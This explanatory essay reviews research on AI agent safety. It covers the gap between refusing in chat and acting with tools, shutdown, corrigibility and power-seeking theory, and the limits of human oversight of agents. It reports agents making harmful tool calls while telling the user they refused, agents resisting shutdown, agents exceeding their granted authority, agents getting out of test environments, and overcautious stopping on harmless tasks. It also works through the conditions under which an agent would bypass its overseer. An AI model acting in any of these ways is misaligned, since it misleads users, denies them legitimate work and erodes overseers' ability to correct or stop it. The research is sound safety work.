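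The researchers tested five open-weight models with three kinds of standing instructions. One kind was neutral, one added safety reminders and one encouraged the model to use its tools.

| Model | Refused in chat | Divergence, all instructions | Neutral | Safety reminders | Tool use encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% | 58% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% | 49% |
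| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% | 25% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% | 20% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% | 18% |

A model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted its behaviour with tools. Qwen and Llama refused about equally often, but Qwen's divergence was more than twice Llama's. Safety reminders helped every model, though Qwen still made unsafe calls on 39 percent of the requests it had refused. Adding pressure raised Qwen's overall divergence to 66 percent and Mistral's to 35 percent, but made little or no difference to the other three.

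Command R's low score is less reassuring than it looks, partly because the model seldom used tools at all. It called a tool on only 11 percent of harmful requests, but it also did so on only 40 percent of harmless ones, compared with 83 percent for Llama. Every call it made on a harmful request was unsafe.

Sometimes a model refused a request and acted on it in the same response. A user asked Gemma to "quietly pull" a patient's full record without submitting an access request. Gemma replied that it could not, citing privacy and ethics, and asked for the patient's number. But it also called the record tool with a number the user had not supplied and requested the protected information, so anyone who read only the reply would have wrongly thought the safeguard had worked.

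Some of the divergence may come from prompt wording and inconsistent answers rather than from access to tools. The agent prompts named tools, while the matching chat prompts never mentioned them. Models also vary in how they answer from one run to the next. Repeating each refused request in chat would show how many refusals disappear without any tools.

### Why refusals fail to carry over

A language model represents a prompt internally as long lists of numbers. Researchers can compare the lists for harmful and harmless prompts to find a pattern, called the refusal direction, that is often strong when the model is about to refuse. Gupta and colleagues found that this pattern was weaker when the model had tools in four of the five models they tested. The pattern's strength also helped predict unsafe tool calls. When one unsafe run and one safe run were picked at random, the pattern was weaker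 in the unsafe run 76 to 86 percent of the time, depending on the model.

The weaker signal does not fully explain the unsafe calls. Restoring it to its strength in chat prevented only 13 to 34 percent of them in four models, mostly by making the models stop calling tools. It prevented 90 percent in Gemma, which had made few unsafe calls to begin with. With the signal restored, 80 to 96 percent of the tool calls that the models did make were still unsafe. The signal seems to affect whether a model acts more than which action it takes.

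Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) turned chatbots into agents one step at a time in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*. They criticised the bank experiment for lacking a condition in which a model could see the tools but was told to reply in words. They added that condition and tested eight open-weight models on AgentHarm, a standard set of harmful agent tasks.

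Instructions that encouraged tool use had little effect on refusals when the models had no tools. Showing them the tools lowered refusals in all eight models, by 6 to 39 percentage points, even with instructions to answer in prose. Telling them to use the tools lowered refusals further. Llama 3.1 8B refused 94 percent of requests in chat, 55 percent when it could see the tools and 10 percent when told to use them. Gemma 4 12B's refusal rate fell only from 94 to 78 percent. The models' internal signals still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but with tools a request had to register as more harmful before a model would refuse.

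Formatting may be part of the cause. Developers usually describe tools to a model in a rigid layout of brackets, field names and data types. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewrote these descriptions as plain text while keeping their meaning. They measured how well the refusal signal in Llama 3.1 8B separated harmful from harmless requests, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

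| What the prompt contained | Separation |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 0.93 |
| Tools in the usual format | 0.74 |
| The same tools in plain text | 0.89 |
| Nonsense words in the usual format | 0.78 |

The format caused most of the harm, even when the words in it were meaningless. Pan and colleagues suggest that models trained to use tools have learned to treat the format as a cue to act.

They used this finding to build a safeguard. Before the agent starts, the same model reads the request alongside plain-text descriptions of the tools and judges whether carrying it out would be unsafe. With this check, the average refusal rate on AgentHarm rose from 24 to 71 percent across four models, including the commercial models GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash. A similar check that kept the usual format raised it to only 45 percent.

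These results weaken the case that the ability to act itself makes models less safe. Rewriting a tool's description does not change what the tool can do, yet it recovered much of the lost separation. Much of the gap seems to come from a flaw in how developers train models to use tools, which they may be able to correct. Until they do, operators cannot assume a model that refuses a request in chat will also refuse it as an agent.

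### Newer models and longer tasks

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and compared what each model did with what it wrote at the end of the run. Every model had tools in every run, so this was not a paired test of the same model as a chatbot and as an agent. With neutral instructions, Claude avoided forbidden tool calls in 80 percent of runs, GPT-5.2 in 31 percent and the other four in 21 to 33 percent. Safety instructions raised the rate to 95 percent for Claude and 73 percent for GPT-5.2.

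Even with safety instructions, about 5 percent of runs combined a forbidden tool call with a final message that refused the request. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs where it refused. Some of these cases may be less serious than they sound, because the model may have looked up private data and then declined to reveal it.

Cartagena and Teixeira attribute Claude's lead mainly to avoiding tools, since it called none in 74 percent of neutral runs. But Claude should have refused these requests, and an agent refuses by not acting. Avoiding tools is a fault only if the model also avoids them when the request is legitimate.

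Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B are now well behind the best models, which seem to behave better as agents. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in 17 percent of cases, compared with 37 to 52 percent for open-weight models. *SEAM* (2026) gave agents computer tasks in which they had to work out the harm from what was on the screen. Claude Opus 5.5 carried out the harmful action in at most 0.2 percent of runs, but it stopped on 21 percent of harmless tasks. GPT-6.1-sol, at low reasoning effort, completed 84 percent of the harmless tasks and carried out the harmful action in up to 3.6 percent of runs.

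Recent open-weight models still fail to fully refuse many malicious agent tasks. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of such models, gives results for four models on 194 openly malicious tasks. They fully refused between 58 and 72 percent of these, and refused at most 2 percent of legitimate tasks. The results suggest that newer agents are safer, but none comes with a matching chat test, so they don't show whether the gap between chatbots and agents has closed.

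The paired tests are also weak evidence about agents that work alone for hours. Gupta and colleagues gave their models a list of tools but no memory or planning software, and they scored the tool calls without running them. The models therefore could not react to results, accumulate errors or lose an instruction from a long history. Most of the tests also begin with a person asking for something harmful. The bank experiment comes closer to showing how an agent might break a rule during ordinary work, but its tasks were short.

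### How the gap can shrink

Training on agent tasks can restore many of the missing refusals. In *AgentAlign*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) assembled 18,749 examples that paired harmful agent requests with refusals and harmless ones with completed tasks. They built many of the harmless requests from the same sequences of actions as the harmful ones, so a model could not learn to refuse just because a task involved actions such as downloading and running a file.

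| Model | Harmful tasks refused, before → after | Harmless tasks refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0% → 79.5% | 0% → 2.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21.6% → 85.8% | 0% → 5.7% |
| Functionary Small | 52.8% → 88.6% | 0.6% → 12.5% |

The training seemed to do little harm to performance on harmless tasks, where scores fell for Ministral and rose for the other two models. It did more harm to another model, Qwen3 4B, which Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) trained on the same data and tested on harder work in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*. After training, Qwen3 4B behaved safely on 100 percent of AgentHarm tasks at the start of a session, up from 61 percent. But its success on a test of multi-step tool use fell from 64 to 17 percent, largely because it had stopped calling tools, so some of the gain in safety came from making the model a worse agent.

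Developers have since tried to train for safety and usefulness together. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes several such methods, including one that trains an agent to carry out harmless requests, refuse malicious ones and ask the user to confirm sensitive actions.

Sun and colleagues also found that agents became safer after doing routine tasks, without retraining. They presented 400 harmful requests to seven open-weight models, either at the start of a session or after up to 20 routine tasks such as checking a bank balance. Every model was safer after 20 tasks, by 9 to 52 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B behaved safely 6 percent of the time at the start, 39 percent after one task and 58 percent after 20. Gemma 4 26B rose from 83 percent at the start to 92 percent after 20.

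The earlier requests seemed to matter more than the agent's replies. Safety usually rose even when the researchers replaced the replies with stock phrases or random text, although some models then became much worse at using tools. With genuine replies, the models used tools about as well as before. Sun and colleagues suspect, but have not shown, that a run of routine tasks activates an "agent persona" that the standing instructions alone do not. They recommend giving an agent five to ten ordinary tasks before it meets real users.

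AgentHarm and similar tests usually present the harmful request first, so they may test an agent when it is least safe. A longer history therefore doesn't always make an agent less safe, even though it can push an important instruction out of the prompt. But an agent's behavior over twenty short tasks is a poor guide to its behavior over a run of several hours, and an attacker who can open a new session avoids any safety benefit of a longer history.

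### Whether the harm is in the text or in the authority

Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that training agents to refuse is a mistake because it treats actions as text. Instructions for building a weapon are dangerous whoever asks for them, so a model can learn to recognise and withhold them. But a command to delete user 7731 may be routine maintenance or a disaster, depending on who asked for it and what they were allowed to do.

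An agent's action goes too far when it uses authority that the user has not granted. The command alone doesn't show whether this has happened, because it doesn't include what the user authorized. Li and Zhao use the term "action alignment" for behaviour that does what the user intended, stays within the granted authority and does not follow an attacker's instructions.

A refusal score can miss when an agent acts outside *A*. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy one folder, and the agent uses a tool with access to the whole account. It completes the harmless task without refusing, so it gets full marks even though it exceeded its authority.

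Li and Zhao also claim that safety training can make a model less safe. They describe a model that developers had trained to resist instructions hidden in documents. One such instruction was to remove a user as part of a test, to demonstrate account deletion. The model refused this instruction before the training. Afterward, it complied with 78 percent of attacks of this kind, apparently because the attacks lacked the wording it had learned to associate with danger.

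Their broader claim, that training cannot make actions safe because the model never gets information about its authority, is too strong. The bank's prompts stated the limit, and Llama still broke the rules in 63 percent of the plainest requests. The user who wanted the patient's record said outright that there would be no access request. In both cases the model had the information it needed and failed to act on it, and better training could reduce that kind of failure. The argument is much stronger when nobody has told the model its limits, or when an attacker has disguised where an instruction came from.

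Li and Zhao would put the safeguard outside the model. Software would check each tool call against *A*, then allow it, narrow it or pass it to a person. This would work even if the model misinterpreted its authority, and the danger would then depend heavily on how much access people grant. But Li and Zhao acknowledge that nobody has a general way to specify *A* for open-ended tasks. For example, someone who asks an assistant to buy cheesecake ingredients is unlikely to think of ruling out a plane ticket to Japan.

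## What it means to control an AI system

Controlling an AI system requires being able to direct it towards the right task, correct it when it goes wrong, stop it, and undo what it has done. People are usually less able to do each of these things with an agent than with a chatbot, though agency is not always the reason. Software that checks every tool call, as Li and Zhao recommend, can keep an agent within its permissions, but it cannot make the agent do what the user wants within them.

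### Directing, correcting, stopping and undoing

A user directs a chatbot one answer at a time and can reword a question that it misunderstood. An agent's instructions have to cover situations that the user did not foresee. The agent also reads messages from other people, who may direct it too. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine and was supposed to make a profit. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, where customers found it easy to manipulate, it lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

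Correcting an agent's mistake is harder than correcting a chatbot's, because the agent may already have taken many more steps that depend on the mistake, and a person has to find and fix those too. Correcting the underlying model is equally hard in both cases, since developers have to retrain the same weights.

A chatbot stops by itself after each answer. A person can stop an agent at any step by telling the harness to halt the loop, but only if they know something is wrong. Programs the agent has already started may keep running. An abrupt halt can also do damage, for example by leaving half of a company's customer records in an old format and half in a new one. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) cites work by Carey and Everitt that requires people to know enough to request a shutdown when it would help, and requires the shutdown not to cause harm. Researchers have studied stopping more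 than the other three abilities, partly because, as *Human Control* (2023) observes, a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further corrections.

Whether people can undo an AI system's actions depends mostly on what the system can access. A backup can restore a file that an agent deleted, but nobody can recall an email that a customer has already read. If an agent works only on a copy of a folder, its user can undo everything by deleting the copy. Yet even a simple non-agentic program with permission to make payments can send money that nobody can recover.

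### Prediction and containment

A system can be unpredictable and still easy to stop. Deep Blue's opponents could not predict its moves, but anyone in the room could have unplugged it, and none of its chess moves could have prevented that. Some smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain (a ledger shared by many computers), are predictable but hard to stop. Anyone can read a contract's code and work out what payment it will make, but if its developers left out a way to pause it, they may be unable to stop the payment.

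Containment means limiting what a system can affect, whatever it tries to do. An agent on a sealed machine is contained even if it ignores every instruction. An agent with access to a company's email is not contained, but it may be under good control if it follows instructions and stops when told. Containment has the advantage of not relying on the model's good behaviour, but it does rely on the barrier. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* attributes recent cases in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents got out of their test environments to weak barriers rather than malicious intent. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that laboratories responded quickly by tightening restrictions, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

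### Why an agent might avoid shutdown

Stopping an agent would be much harder if it resisted. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that many agents would have a reason to resist. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explains his point that self-preservation is an instrumental goal. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the paper, summarizes this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Even a robot that does not care whether it exists will avoid shutdown if shutdown would prevent it from achieving something else.

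The argument depends on five premises:

1. The system chooses actions according to how well they serve its goal.
2. It would achieve more of that goal by continuing to run than by shutting down.
3. It knows that people might shut it down.
4. It can make shutdown less likely, at a cost smaller than the benefit.
5. It has no other goal that outweighs the benefit.

If all five are true, the system will try to prevent shutdown, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct.

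Agency alone does not make all of the premises true. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, notes that MuZero, a game-playing program like AlphaGo, does not know that people can switch it off and could not stop them if it did. Premises 3 and 4 require knowledge of the wider world and some access to it. Developers give both to agents that work on computers.

Premise 5 is easy to overlook. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An agent with several goals might likewise accept shutdown even though staying on would serve one of them. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad adds that a catastrophe would frustrate many goals, so an agent that cares at all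 about human welfare has a strong reason to stop if its actions are about to cause one. The argument that an agent would resist shutdown is therefore more convincing when the agent is carrying on with a routine task than when it knows that continuing would lead to disaster.

### Corrigibility

In their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, Nate Soares and colleagues asked how to design an agent that would not resist correction. They called an agent corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", a definition that *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes. Such an agent would let its programmers alter it or turn it off, and would not manipulate or deceive them. It would tend to repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, and would preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it changed.

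One approach is to give the agent two ways of scoring outcomes and let a button switch between them. In the notation of *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), the agent maximises

*U*_N, its score for normal work, if nobody presses the button

*U*_S, its score for shutting down, if someone does

The two scores are hard to balance. Suppose the agent expects 10 points from continuing to work. It gains by protecting itself from the button if shutting down is worth 5 points, and by pressing the button itself if shutting down is worth 15. It has no reason to interfere only when shutting down is worth exactly 10, and the value of its work keeps changing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that Soares and colleagues could at best make the agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. *Absolutist AI* (2023) calls this balance nearly impossible to achieve.

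Even an agent perfectly indifferent to shutdown would meet only some of the conditions, because it would have no reason to repair a broken shutdown button. Making the agent prefer shutdown is safer, but *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes that an agent that wants to shut down will do that instead of its job.

### The power-seeking theorems

Omohundro's argument assumes that an agent can achieve most goals more easily if it stays on. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a mathematical version of this claim. In its model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on its current state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most reward. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave.

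For example, suppose an agent must choose where to spend the rest of time: switched off, in room A or in room B. The three options are worth 3, 2 and 1 points per step, in some order. There are six ways to assign these rewards, and being switched off is worth the most in only two of them. In the other four, the optimal policy avoids shutdown. If there were 1,000 options with different rewards, including shutdown, then shutdown would be the best choice in only one of every 1,000 arrangements.

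Turner and colleagues define "most" by taking any set of rewards, considering every way of rearranging it among the states, and counting how many arrangements favour each option. In Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost enters a permanent "game over" state, while a player who survives can reach thousands of other states. Avoiding the ghost is therefore optimal under most arrangements, including ones very different from the game's usual scoring.

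They define power as how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over the rewards it might have:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of (*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*))

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state *s*, with later rewards counting for less. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, which the agent cannot change. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state with no exit has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. Power in this sense means having options, and an agent can have it without controlling anyone else.

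The shutdown result relies on several assumptions:

- The agent follows an optimal policy, which trained systems rarely do.
- It always knows which state it is in, and the number of states is finite.
- It maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so rewards along the way do not matter.
- Shutdown is a single state with no exit, and staying on leads to other places where the agent could settle.
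- Every arrangement of the rewards counts equally.

The equal counting is the hardest assumption to defend, because developers do not pick rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. They also conjecture, but have not proved, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense.

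Thorstad objects to the counting with a thought experiment. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. If agents really would enter, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. But if agents would avoid Dreamland because it is much like being switched off, the number of states is a poor guide to what they will do.

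In later work, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. Thorstad replies that models learn general lessons from training. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one.

These objections are good reasons not to treat the theorems as forecasts about trained agents. They are weaker against the informal version of the premise, because developers train agents to finish tasks, and an agent usually has to keep running to finish one.

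### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for conditions in which an agent would have an incentive to leave its off switch alone. In their model, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is unsure whether the human would like the result of a possible action. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

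Suppose the robot estimates an 80 percent chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 20 percent chance that it is worth −20. Switching off is worth 0. Let *e* be the probability that the human makes the wrong decision, whether the action is good or bad.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (80%) | If the action is bad (20%) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | 10 | −20 | 4 |
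| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect human | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Defer to a human who errs | 10(1 − *e*) | −20*e* | 8 − 12*e* |

A human who never makes mistakes allows good actions and blocks bad ones, so deferring is worth 0.8 × 10, or 8. This is twice the value of acting immediately, even though the robot estimates that the action is probably good. If the human errs with probability *e*, the value of deferring falls to 8 − 12*e*, which is greater than 4 only when *e* is below one third. Above that, the robot does better by bypassing the human.

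A more confident robot tolerates less human error. If it thought the action had a 95 percent chance of being good, acting would be worth 8.5 and deferring would be worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*, so it would stop deferring once *e* exceeded about 10 percent. If it were certain that the action was worth +4, deferring would be worth only 4(1 − *e*), and any chance of human error would make it bypass the human. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, likewise found that an AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human values.

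Sometimes the robot would be right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not give the child an off switch. But the same reasoning would lead an overconfident agent to ignore a competent adult, because the agent relies on its own estimates of the action's value and the human's error rate, and either may be wrong.

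The robot must also treat the human's decision as information about whether the action is good, since that is the only reason to wait for it. If a switch turned the robot off at random half the time, it would block good actions as often as bad ones. Waiting would then be worth only 2, and the robot would have a reason to disable the switch.

The game leaves out a large part of the problem by assuming that the robot aims to serve the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes building such an agent as a difficult open problem. According to *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), an agent that learns human values from a faulty model of them may ignore a shutdown command. For instance, a robot whose model left out the possibility of a −20 outcome would expect no benefit from asking. Better information is not a complete remedy, because in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*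 (2024), where the human and the AI each know things the other does not, giving either of them more information can increase or decrease how much the AI defers.

### Attempts to remove the incentive

Other researchers have tried to design agents that accept shutdown even if their goals are wrong. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's 2016 paper *Safely Interruptible Agents* considers agents that learn from rewards. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a reward for each room it cleans, and its owner halts it whenever it goes near the stairs. The robot may learn that it earns less when its owner is around and start to avoid its owner. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* explains that the key to preventing this is treating an interruption as part of the agent's own behaviour instead of something its environment does to it. The robot then has no reason to learn to avoid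 its owner.

This approach addresses what an agent learns from interruptions, so it would not help much with a language model that has already read about off switches. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also objects that neither this method nor balancing the two scores ensures that an agent is honest, or that any agents it creates will accept shutdown.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley's theorems in *The shutdown problem* show how hard it is to design a useful agent that won't interfere with its own shutdown button. They apply to agents whose preferences meet certain conditions. If such an agent prefers that nobody press the button, it will try to prevent them. Agents that discriminate between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether the button is pressed. More patient agents will sacrifice more now to affect whether someone presses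 it later, although patience is also useful for long tasks.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes dropping one of the usual conditions, that an agent can rank any two outcomes. His agent would have preferences only between trajectories in which it shuts down after the same number of steps. It would have no preference between a short trajectory and a long one, however good either was. Thornley compares this to having no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint choc chip, while still preferring mint choc chip to mint.

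For example, suppose that blocking the shutdown button costs an agent 1 point but makes a long run much more likely.

| Choice | Value of a short run | Value of a long run | Chance of a long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 2 | 10 | 10% |
| Block the button | 1 | 9 | 90% |

An ordinary maximiser blocks the button, because blocking is worth 8.2 on average and leaving it alone is worth 2.8. Thornley's agent ignores how likely a short or long run is and compares the two choices at each length. It leaves the button alone because that gives it 2 rather than 1 in a short run and 10 rather than 9 in a long one. This works only if blocking the button lowers the agent's payoff for a run of the same length. If blocking made no difference to that payoff, the agent would have no preference and might block the button by chance.

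Developers would train such agents by giving them less reward for repeatedly choosing the same run length. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley et al.) tested this on simple agents that moved around a grid. The agents learned to vary the length of their runs and to pursue their goal effectively within each length.

Thorstad objects that this makes agents less useful. In one of his examples, an agent can press a button that extends a game from two steps to five, which gives it time to collect more coins. An ordinary agent presses the button, while a neutral one chooses between the two lengths at random, however many coins are available. This loss of usefulness is hard to avoid, because an agent that extends its run whenever that helps its goal has the same incentive that makes agents hard to shut down.

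### Whether language-model agents fit the argument

Most of this theory describes agents that maximise a score. Nobody writes such a score into a language model, and Thorstad notes that it may be wrong to model AI agents as maximising a goal at all. To illustrate how models treat a single goal, he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused, saying that its goal would be to save lives. The model evidently treated the task as having limits. But it was answering a question in chat, and models that refuse a harmful request in chat sometimes carry it out when they have tools.

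Thorstad also argues that an agent can want to continue its task and still be willing to stop. His dog would rather keep things it picks up on walks, but drops them when asked. Thornley's theorems assume that an agent cares only about what happens after it interferes with the shutdown button, not about the interference itself. An agent that cared about respecting people's wishes would not fit that assumption once someone had asked it to stop.

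The argument does not depend on the agent being a maximiser, because Thornley's theorems cover a wider class of agents. They require only that an agent act as if it had certain beliefs and preferences, whatever is happening inside it. A strong habit of finishing tasks could be enough to make an agent carry on after someone tells it to stop. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that none of seven current models complied with every shutdown request, although overall non-compliance was only 0.8 to 3.6 percent, depending on the set of tasks.

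Developers can make an agent easier to stop without first settling what goals its model has. They can put the off switch in the harness, where it works regardless of what the model outputs, provided the agent cannot change the harness. Preventing such changes is difficult if the agent has permission to edit any file on the computer where the harness runs.

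## Human oversight of single answers and of long runs of actions

An off switch in the harness helps only if somebody notices that the agent needs to be stopped. A chatbot's user can take as long as they like to judge one finished answer, while an agent's user has to judge many small actions, often at the agent's pace, and work out their combined effect.

### From one answer to a stream of actions

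Oversight was simplest when AI systems only made predictions, because the overseer had one result to check, such as a risk score. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) explain in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that chatbots made oversight harder by producing long texts and programs that often have no single correct version to compare them with. Agents also take many intermediate actions, faster than anyone can properly review them.

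Suppose a user asks a coding agent to speed up a slow website. To oversee the whole run, the user has to:

1. decide beforehand which files, commands and websites the agent may use;
2. read the agent's plan and judge whether it fits the request;
3. answer permission prompts, each of which asks whether the agent may run a particular command;
4. watch what happens between prompts, and interrupt if the agent gets stuck or drifts from the plan;
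5. check the finished website, and also what the agent did to produce it.

A chatbot's user would only have to check the suggested code, but the agent's user also has to check the actions, because the website can be fast even if the agent deleted a backup along the way. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) describes the code and the actions as things to check separately.

The permission prompts are harder to answer than they look. Whether it is safe to delete a folder depends on what the folder contains, which may depend on what the agent did ten steps earlier. If an agent takes 200 actions in an hour and each needs a minute's thought, reviewing them all takes more than three hours, so the user must either slow the agent down or let most actions through with little scrutiny. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) notes that users also have fewer chances to see what an agent is doing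 when it works in the background.

Developers seem to deal with this by overseeing agents mostly before and after the run. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). The researchers and 12 of the users worked at Microsoft. The developers set limits in advance, drew up plans with the agent and reviewed its finished work, but rarely watched it run. The researchers suspect this was because the developers gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so they provide little evidence about how people oversee agents that run for hours.

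### What automation does to the person watching

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes a problem with human oversight of automated systems. As Mitchell and her co-authors summarise it, the more a system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness decline, so the operator is least prepared to step in when it matters most. This happens because automation takes over the routine work that kept the operator in practice and leaves them only the rare emergencies.

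One developer in the interview study had a mild version of this experience. They wanted to make a very small change, something like a different font size, to a program an agent had written. They spent quite a bit of time working out how the code worked, whereas someone who had written it would have known where to look.

Overseers can also lose situation awareness, which means perceiving and understanding what is happening in the system. People who carry out a task themselves keep track of its state without trying, but someone who returns to an agent after 20 minutes has to work out what it has done, what it is trying to do now and which of its assumptions have proved wrong.

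Approval fatigue is a more immediate problem. People who approve one harmless request after another stop paying close attention. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit rather than growing trust in the agent.

A reviewer's skills fade over months, their awareness of a run fades over the course of that run, and their attention fades over a series of prompts. A short break might restore their attention, but it would not restore their skills and would reduce their awareness of the run.

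Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". This is too broad for the evidence they cite on skills, much of which concerns people who used AI to do their work rather than people who supervised it. As initial evidence, they cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Such effects would apply to chatbots as much as to agents. Loss of situation awareness and approval fatigue are more closely tied to agency, because the first requires a process that continues without the person and the second requires repeated requests for permission.

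They also describe how the problem could make itself worse. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the training will reward confident summaries and oversimplified plans. Those would make the next user's review even more superficial. This could happen without anyone intending it, but so far it is only a possibility.

### One dangerous command among many

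The largest experiment on approval fatigue comes from Anthropic, which published it to explain a change to its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, the agent used to ask for permission before most actions. The new default is auto mode, in which a separate AI classifier reviews the agent's tool calls and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

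The testers blocked 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and the automated check blocked 89 percent of them. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two blocked a command, and the remaining figures can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

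The testers would have added little as a second safeguard after the check. They caught only six of the 116 commands that it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16.

Testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's performance stayed level. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. Fatigue also explains only part of the failure, since testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on.

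Anthropic sells Claude Code and had a commercial reason to show that people could safely stop approving each action. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose and may have assumed that no command could do damage in a test environment. A developer whose own customer database was at stake might read more carefully. The article also doesn't report a false alarm rate, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent. The result is good evidence that people can approve many obviously dangerous commands, but 13.6 percent is a poor estimate of how often developers catch them in real work.

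Usage figures suggest that people review plans more critically than individual permission requests. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but only 3 percent of permission requests. This gap does not prove that they review requests carelessly. Most requests are probably safe, as Anthropic acknowledges, and users may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach. Still, a plan arrives once and concerns choices on which the user probably has an opinion. A permission prompt usually shows a raw command on a single line, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies as the least informative of the common designs.

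Even an alert reviewer would be unable to judge some prompts, because they leave out the information needed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

Many users respond by turning off the permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62 percent of users have either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command. Requiring users to approve every action may therefore lead to less review than the designers intended.

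### Approving less and interrupting more

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often. In Anthropic's February 2026 usage study, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. New users interrupted the agent in about 5 percent of turns and experienced users in about 9 percent, where a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

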